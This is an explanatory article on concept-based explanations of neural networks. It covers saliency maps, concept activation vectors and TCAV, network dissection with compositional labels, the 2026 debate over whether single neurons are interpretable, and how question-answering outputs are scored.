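# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, from image recognition to text question answering

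## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned, or why it gave a particular output, in terms that people use themselves. For example, it might say that a network called a photo a zebra largely because of the stripes, rather than list the two hundred pixels that counted most. A concept here is any property or idea that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as a texture, a beak, negation in a sentence, or the gender of a job candidate. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers from about 2017 and then tried to apply them to text, where concepts are harder to define.

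Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists four meanings. One is a property, such as "beak", that a person defines in advance and usually illustrates with labelled examples. The others are clusters of similar inputs that a network forms in training, representative training examples, and phrases from a written description of a class. Some explanations relate a concept to an output class ("beak" counts towards "parrot"), some tie a concept to a single neuron, and some show which part of an input best matches the concept.

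### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. In an image classifier, the first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixel values, the next layer computes another set from those, and so on until the last layer gives one number for each class. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A unit is a part of a layer that produces activations, either a single neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a filter that responds to the same small pattern wherever it occurs in the picture.

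Training sets the strength of the connections between layers, and nobody decides what any unit should represent, but some units end up representing something recognisable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, other researchers found neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation.

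Suppose a layer has three units (real layers have hundreds or thousands). A photo of a zebra then produces three activations, a₁, a₂ and a₃, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A photo of a taxi produces another point. The rest of the network uses an image's activations to compute an output score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

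Suppose the zebra logit equals 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5a₃. Raising a₁ by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and raising a₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The gradient is the list of the logit's rates of change with respect to each activation, here (2, −1, 0.5). In a real network, the logit is a curved function of the activations, so the gradient differs from photo to photo and describes the effect of small changes only.

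To represent stripes, researchers collect photos of striped things and random photos, run both through the network and record the activations. They then train a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones with a flat boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side, a concept activation vector, or CAV. If the CAV for stripes were (0.6, 0, 0.8), a small step along it would change the zebra logit at a rate of 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. This rate is the conceptual sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" for this photo, and the TCAV method counts how often it is positive across many zebra photos.

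### Saliency maps and what they leave out

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels instead of the activations, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the logit. Overlaying these values on the photo gives a map with bright patches where the network was most sensitive. Later variants smooth the gradient or pass credit backwards through the layers by other rules, but produce the same sort of picture.

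An attribution map of a zebra photo might highlight the animal's flank. This would fit equally well with a network that relies on stripes, on black-and-white colouring, or on the outline of the belly. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, a photo that a network labels "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network used the colour or the shape of these parts. Maps for other birds in the data also almost always highlight the head or upper body. Viewers have to guess which feature mattered, and they may guess wrong.

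Kim and colleagues tested how well people can tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then indicated roughly whether it had relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how much the object and the caption had each mattered. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar later reported in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) that people who saw TCAV scores were almost always right. The original paper describes no such group, so this claim is less well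 supported than the 52% figure.

There is also evidence that the bright patches can mislead. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made three training sets from 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half the photos of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. On a standard measure of how well they ranked dogs above cats, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.92 when the watermark tracked the class and 0.79 when it did not.

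A useful explanation would highlight the watermark only for networks that rely on it. All five mapping methods highlighted it for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance that the maps gave to that area, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a plain edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network. The experiment covers one pair of classes and uses the mapping methods at their default settings, but it undermines the common argument that a map highlighting an artefact shows that the network relies on it.

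Maps over text, which assign a score to each word or piece of a word, have the same ambiguity. If a model that screens job applications gives high scores to "she" and "nursing", a reader cannot tell from the scores whether gender or occupation influenced the decision. People grasp a highlighted region of a photo at a glance, but *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) points out that scores on every word of a long document can overwhelm the reader. There is also no obvious way to add up word scores over thousands of documents that share few words.

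### A translation between two vocabularies

Kim and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a mismatch between two mathematical spaces. A network's states belong to a space *E*ₘ, whose basic directions are things like pixel values and neural activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose directions are the concepts they can recognise. An interpretation is a function *g*: *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ that maps the network's states to human concepts. When *g* is linear, as with a CAV, Kim and colleagues call this linear interpretability.

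Nobody can write down the directions of *E*ₕ, so the method defines each concept by examples. To define "curly", one might gather pictures of curly hairstyles and textures. The pictures do not have to come from the network's training data, and "curly" does not have to be one of its classes, so a doctor or lawyer can test an idea that the network's designers never considered.

Kim and colleagues accept that *g* will fail on some states and cannot cover every human concept. The people who collect the examples also choose which concepts the explanation can use. If the network relies on a concept they didn't include, the explanation will omit it without indicating that anything is missing. A linear *g* also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in some layer. Yeh and colleagues call this a common assumption of such methods, and it can hold for one concept or layer and fail for another.

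### What an explanation is a claim about

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns a whole class or the model in general. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which introduces a method that scores concepts for single images, gives a local example in which a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. This helps explain the error in that photo but reveals little about how the network classifies dalmatians in general. Kim and colleagues give a global example. They found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, which reveals a bias in the class but doesn't establish why any particular photo got the label. According to Calderon and Reichart, a physician needs a local explanation about a particular patient, while a scientist usually wants a global one.

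Faithfulness and plausibility are separate qualities of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For the network that learned to spot dogs by their watermark, an explanation that credited the ears and muzzle would convince almost anyone but miss what the network had learned. The same paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge acts on it.

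Faithfulness is harder to test than plausibility. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people, but they can't observe a model's reasoning directly to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model. It is therefore reasonable to ask which test supports a claim that an explanation is faithful.

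The easiest mistake to make with concepts is to confuse being encoded with being used. A concept is encoded if it can be read from the activations, and used if changing it changes the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows how much the two can differ. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on the 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property from the activations, to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

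In the simplest of their models, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. When that type of model started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%. A good probe score therefore shows that tense can be read from the model, but not whether the model uses that information.

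### Answering questions about text

Language models take in text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each layer computes a separate set of activations for every token, so a ten-token question gives ten points in that layer's activation space. Question answering comes in three main forms, which differ in what the model outputs and therefore in what there is to explain.

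*QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, uses the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879" and the question of when Einstein was born as an example. In extractive question answering, the model has to mark the part of the passage that answers the question, here the token "1879". A typical extractive model predicts the first and last tokens of the answer. Such answers are easy to grade, but this format only allows questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage.

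In the multiple-choice form, the model gets a short list of options, such as 1879 and 1880. One common design, which *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024) describes, pairs the question with each option, computes one number per pair and applies softmax across them. These numbers are the closest equivalent in question answering to the zebra logit. The options can go beyond what the passage states, but they can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options make chance about 10%. A model can therefore use the options alone to find the right answer, though, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues acknowledge,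 a model that sees the question doesn't necessarily do this.

In the free form, the model writes its own answer. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, adds one token to the text and repeats. It may always choose the most likely token, which gives the same answer every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which may give a different answer on each run. This form allows any question, but grading is harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

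The same method can score an answer that the model has not written. Suppose the answer is "in 1879", which consists of two tokens. If the model gives "in" a probability of 0.5 after the question, and "1879" a probability of 0.4 after "in", the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In practice people add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe ways to compare answers using these probabilities. One can list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", or compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Comparing full texts favours short answers, since every further token lowers the total. To correct for this, one can divide the log-probability by the number of characters. One can also subtract the log-probability that the answer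 has without the question, which corrects for phrases that are likely anywhere.

Two set-ups that differed in several of these choices ranked six Norwegian language models in largely opposite orders. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same news questions with five options and with none, and accuracy was lower without options by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. Measuring a concept's influence on an answer therefore requires first deciding which number represents the answer, whether the concept is in the question, the passage or the options. A finding about the probability of the letter "B" may not hold for the sentence that the same model writes without listed options.

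## Finding what a single unit responds to: network dissection

Network dissection labels the individual units of an image classifier with concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each unit as if it were a detector for some concept and measured how well it picked out that concept in labelled pictures. If a unit's strongest activations fall on table lamps more than on anything else, its label is "lamp". The procedure works on any convolutional network and only requires running the pictures through it, without computing gradients or doing further training.

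### The Broden dataset

To check whether a unit responds to the parts of a picture that show lamps, one needs pictures in which someone has marked the lamps. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections (ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset) into a dataset called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It has six categories of concept: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

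Most of the labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped distinctions such as left and right, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Software assigned the colour labels. Scene labels, such as "kitchen", and texture labels apply to the whole picture. A label needed at least ten examples to be included. Scene labels have an average of 38 pictures each, and object labels 491.

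### From activations to a label

A convolutional unit applies the same filter at many positions, so it produces a small grid of activations for each picture, perhaps 13 × 13. Network dissection first runs all of Broden through the network and collects these grids. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture. With 1,000 pictures and a 13 × 13 grid, there would be 169,000 activations, and 845 of them would exceed the threshold. Each unit has its own threshold, so that units with generally weak activations can still be compared fairly with others.

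The grid is much coarser than the picture, so the third step enlarges it to the picture's size by interpolating between grid points. The pixels where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, the area where the unit "fires".

Finally, one compares this mask with the pixels labelled for each concept. If *M*(*x*) is the set of pixels in picture *x* where the unit fires and *L*(*x*) is the set labelled with the concept, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

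IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

The numerator counts the pixels that are in both sets and the denominator counts those in at least one, each summed over the pictures. The sums leave out pictures with no labels in the concept's category. For example, if nobody has labelled a picture for textures, the data don't record whether it contains a particular texture. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues counted the unit as a detector if that score was above 0.04.

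This threshold is low. Suppose the pictures contain 20 million pixels, so that a unit fires on about 100,000 of them, and "lamp" covers 60,000. If the two sets share 10,000 pixels, their union is 100,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 150,000 and the IoU is 10,000 / 150,000, or 0.067. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 90% of the pixels it fires on are outside the lamps and it fires on only a sixth of the lamp pixels. Still, a unit that fired without regard to lamps would fire on only about 0.5% of the lamp pixels, or 300, compared with 10,000 here. A label from network dissection therefore means that a unit responds to a concept much more than chance would predict, not that it responds only to that concept.

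The score also depends on how much of the pictures a concept covers. A colour that covered 20% of all pixels could score at most 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 for a unit that fires on 0.5% of them, even if the unit fired only on that colour. Scene labels are limited in a similar way, because they cover entire pictures and a unit may fire on only a small part of each. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also mean that Broden lacks the right concept. They found that cut-offs other than 0.04 changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than claims that a particular unit is or isn't a detector.

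### How good the labels are

Bau and colleagues had online raters check the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise places. For each unit, raters saw 15 pictures with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the automatic label or one that people had written for the same unit in an earlier study. Bau and colleagues kept only the units for which raters accepted the human label, then measured how often raters accepted the automatic label for these units and how often a second group of raters accepted the human one.

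| Layer | Units kept | Human labels accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% at conv5 is a share of the 194 units that people could already label, so it amounts to about 138 of the layer's 256 units. The raters also saw only the strongest responses, where a unit is likely to look most consistent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden having too few simple patterns to describe what early layers detect. Some disagreements were about wording or emphasis. For one conv4 unit, the procedure chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and both could fit the same pictures.

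Other results fit how the networks were trained. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, while more objects and parts appeared at conv5. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input contained no colour.

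### What the rotation experiment shows

Earlier work gave a reason to doubt that single units were worth labelling, because it had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If that was true, a label such as "lamp" would show nothing special about a unit, since almost any direction in the layer's activation space would have yielded some label.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's conv5 layer. As an example with two units, suppose a₁ responds to stripes and a₂ to wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2. Because b₁ is high for both stripes and wheels, it is harder to name. The rotation loses no information, since (b₁ − b₂)/√2 gives back a₁ exactly. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, it will produce the same outputs as before.

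Bau and colleagues did this with all 256 units, using a random rotation that made each new axis a mix of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number fell as the angle grew. The rotated layer can tell apart exactly the same pictures as the original, so whether units match human concepts is separate from how accurate the network is. Similarly, training AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed at about 50%.

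The experiment shows that some directions in that layer are easier to name than others. It doesn't show that each concept has its own unit. It compared units only with random directions, and a direction fitted to a concept, such as a CAV, might match that concept better than any single unit does. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units. The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. Network dissection compares activations with labels but never changes an activation to see how the output responds, so it can show at most that a concept is encoded.

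### Labels that combine concepts

A single word from a fixed list often describes a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the procedure to logical formulas built with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their scene classifier had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. It included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other places to play sport, but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responded to sports grounds in general, so the label "bullring" was misleading.

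There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one concept, keeps the best ten again, and so on. Across the units of the classifier's last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same pixels, so the content of the formulas is more informative than the increase. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

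It can be hard to judge whether the concepts in a unit's formula are related. One unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search listed things that have them. Mu and Andreas counted 28 of the 128 units as cases like this, which could be mistaken for polysemantic units.

Mu and Andreas also partly tested whether the network uses the units they studied. These units feed directly into the class scores, so the connecting weights show which classes each unit favours. They could change the network's output in predictable ways by pasting patches into pictures to target particular units. This is better evidence that a unit matters to the output than any overlap score.

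Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid this by calculating, for every partial formula, the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of it could reach. If the highest value for one partial formula is below the lowest value for another, the first can't lead to the best formula, so the algorithm drops it. The formula that remains at the end is the best one of the permitted length and form. On Broden, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet (all image networks).

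The optimal algorithm improved the fit only slightly. Among the ResNet units where the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. But the wording of a label can matter more than its score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No picture in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support this part of the label. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes only flowers in dining rooms, and this can be tested on the pictures.

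The guarantee means only that no permitted formula over the given concepts fits these pictures better. A unit that responds to something missing from the list will still get a wrong label. The algorithm is also slow on Broden, taking about 96 minutes per unit. An ordinary beam search takes roughly as long, but the improved beam searches that La Rosa and Gilpin also tested took about two minutes. The algorithm slows down further for units whose best score is under 0.04, for which many formulas fit about equally badly, and La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for those.

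Both methods use only the top 0.5% of activations by default. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead clusters a unit's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each range. A unit might have one label for its strongest responses and another for its moderate ones, a difference that a single threshold would miss.

### Labels from vision-language models

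All these methods need pictures in which someone has marked the concepts. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate text labels for units, notes that compositional labels require these markings, called masks, and apply mainly to convolutional units. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, can avoid this requirement because they can score how well any phrase matches any picture. A researcher can record a unit's activation on many unlabelled pictures and look for the phrase whose scores rise and fall with that activation. La Rosa and Gilpin cite six papers from 2022 to 2024 that use large pretrained models to describe units in words.

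The main gain is a larger vocabulary. "Vertical rails" becomes a possible label as soon as someone thinks of the phrase or the model generates it, and no one has to outline any rails. The drawback is that the label now depends on a second network. If that network associates cots with nurseries, a unit that responds to the bars of a cot may get the label "nursery". A score for the whole picture can't correct this, because it doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bars or the wallpaper. A compromise is to have a model draw the masks and then calculate the IoU as before. The overlap is only as reliable as the masks, but it still tests where the unit fires.

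### The 2026 argument over single units

By the early 2020s, many researchers no longer saw single units as the natural thing to interpret, because they kept finding polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous was a unit in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores several unrelated concepts in the same units. On that view, researchers can't interpret the units directly and first have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

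In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to find some of the original evidence for this account, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the confusion on design faults in InceptionV1 and weak tools. Researchers could interpret almost none of the units in the original network's last layer. After Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had units for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the unit that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both.

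This resembles the vertical rails in Mu and Andreas's classifier and has the same weakness, because with enough ingenuity people can find something in common between most pairs of things after the fact. A better test is to predict which new pictures with a V shape but no cats or cars will activate the unit.

Cammarata extends the argument to language models and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the strongest models' workings is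 understood. The two percentages measure different things, since someone could label every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together.

More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Cammarata and others at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model. The model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the weak activations ignored by methods such as network dissection have little effect. Short descriptions of the neurons were also enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. The paper accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

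inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron has a clear label, an explanation of a single prediction may therefore involve far more of them than anyone can read. The post doesn't test whether the neurons have one main job each.

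Network dissection labels a unit by the inputs that activate it. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead described a neuron by what it adds to the model's output when it is active. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An existing automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts in different contexts, so this figure can't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

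Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition probably occurs in a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in its neurons. If so, neurons could be interpreted one at a time, but a concept in the residual stream would have to be located as a direction rather than a single coordinate.

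In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful single neurons are in practice. Neurons they selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

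## Testing whether a named concept matters: TCAV

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how a network's score for a class responds to a concept that a person has chosen. Network dissection, by contrast, starts with a unit and looks for a concept that fits it. With TCAV, a researcher can test whether the concept "striped" affects the score for "zebra" even if no single unit detects stripes. Kim and colleagues presented the method in July 2018 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and much of the later work on concepts builds on it.

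### From pictures to a direction

A CAV for stripes comes from a linear classifier that separates the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The concept pictures can come from a labelled collection such as Broden or from a search engine. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures for some concepts. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 pictures of striped textures.

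The researcher then chooses a layer and records its activations for both sets of pictures. If the layer is convolutional, TCAV joins the grids of all its units into one list of numbers. A layer of 256 units with 13 × 13 grids gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.

The classifier multiplies each of a picture's activations *a* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*, which gives *w* · *a* + *b*. If the total is above zero, it classifies the picture as "striped". Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the classifications match the labels as well as possible. The boundary between the two classes is where the total is zero. The weights *w*, treated as a direction, are normal (perpendicular) to this boundary. Dividing *w* by its length gives a CAV of length 1 that points towards the striped side.

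With so many dimensions and so few pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if both sets are random, so the classifier's accuracy is informative only on pictures not used in training. Kim and colleagues held back a test set a third the size of the training set and found that accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. High accuracy on new pictures means that the layer encodes the concept, but the network may still not use it.

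### From a direction to a score

To get closer to use, TCAV measures how the class's logit changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations that photo *x* produces at the chosen layer, *h* the function by which the rest of the network turns those activations into the logit, and *v* the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity for this photo is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV:

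*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The middle expression is the change in the logit after a step of length ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number with less computation, by multiplying the gradient and the CAV coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive when that angle is less than 90 degrees.

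The TCAV score is the share of the class's photos for which the sensitivity is positive. If *X* is the set of photos, then

TCAV score = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the zebra logit differs from photo to photo, and four zebra photos might give these results:

| Photo | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
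|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 | −0.06 |
| D | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.56 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the zebra logit. Several concepts can each score 0.9 for the same class, so the scores need not add up to 1.

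Photo B counts as much as photo A, although its sensitivity is 25 times smaller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could take size into account, and Captum's software reports both the score and a measure of size. Captum's tutorial tests stripes on 50 zebra photos with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. At one layer, the score was 1.00 with each of two random sets, but the measure of size was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

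Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read a score near 1 as a sign that the concept's influence is mainly positive, near 0.5 as a sign that it is neutral, and near 0 as a sign that it is mainly negative. They add that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a score of 0 could in principle come from a network that ignores the concept. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the concept might hardly affect any photo, or it might strongly raise the logit for half of them and strongly lower it for the rest.

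Sensitivity is also limited because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a network already detects the stripes in a photo so strongly that slightly more of them would not change the zebra logit, the sensitivity would be near zero, even if removing the stripes would make the logit fall sharply. Captum's tutorial instead uses integrated gradients, which reflect a larger change by averaging the gradient over several steps between a neutral baseline and the actual photo.

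### Testing whether a score could be chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets, and that CAV has a TCAV score for every class. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the concept pictures fixed and retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a different random set. Each run gives a separate CAV and score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

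The test uses 0.5 because the scores of meaningless CAVs, trained on two random sets of pictures, centre on that value. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Li describes a version of the test that measures such scores directly by training a second group of CAVs, with random pictures in place of the concept pictures, and comparing the two groups.

Testing many concepts makes it likely that one will pass by chance. Kim and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by two, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. Li says to divide by the number of concepts tested, which is stricter when there are more than two.

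In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", which makes little sense. Its CAV failed the test, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

A concept can pass the test and still matter little. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1 / √500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes. Yet the sensitivity is positive for an average of only 52% of the photos. The test also can't reveal a fault in the concept pictures, since every run uses the same ones. If all the striped pictures show fabric, the CAV may partly represent fabric in all 500 runs.

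Few people now do 500 runs. Li recommends at least 10 random sets, and the sample command on Kim and colleagues' code page sets the number of random experiments to 2, which is far too few for a serious test. The number matters because scores can vary widely between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) write in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that one run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5. Newer versions such as α-TCAV try to reduce this variation by replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one.

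### Relative CAVs

Li reproduces a zebra example with 10 random sets of 50 pictures each. "Striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test, but "dotted" failed. Zebras don't have zigzags, but zigzags look somewhat like stripes, so the two concepts' CAVs probably point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues expect this with related concepts and suggest contrasting them directly. For example, a classifier can separate brown hair from black hair instead of from random pictures. The normal to its boundary is a relative CAV.

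Suppose one unit responds to hair of any colour and another is more active for brown hair than for black. The ordinary CAVs might be (0.8, 0.6) for brown hair and (0.8, −0.6) for black hair. If a class depends on hair but not on its colour, its gradient might be (1, 0), and the sensitivity would be 0.8 for both concepts. Someone who tested only brown hair might conclude that colour mattered. The relative CAV would point roughly along (0, 1), and the sensitivity along it would be 0.

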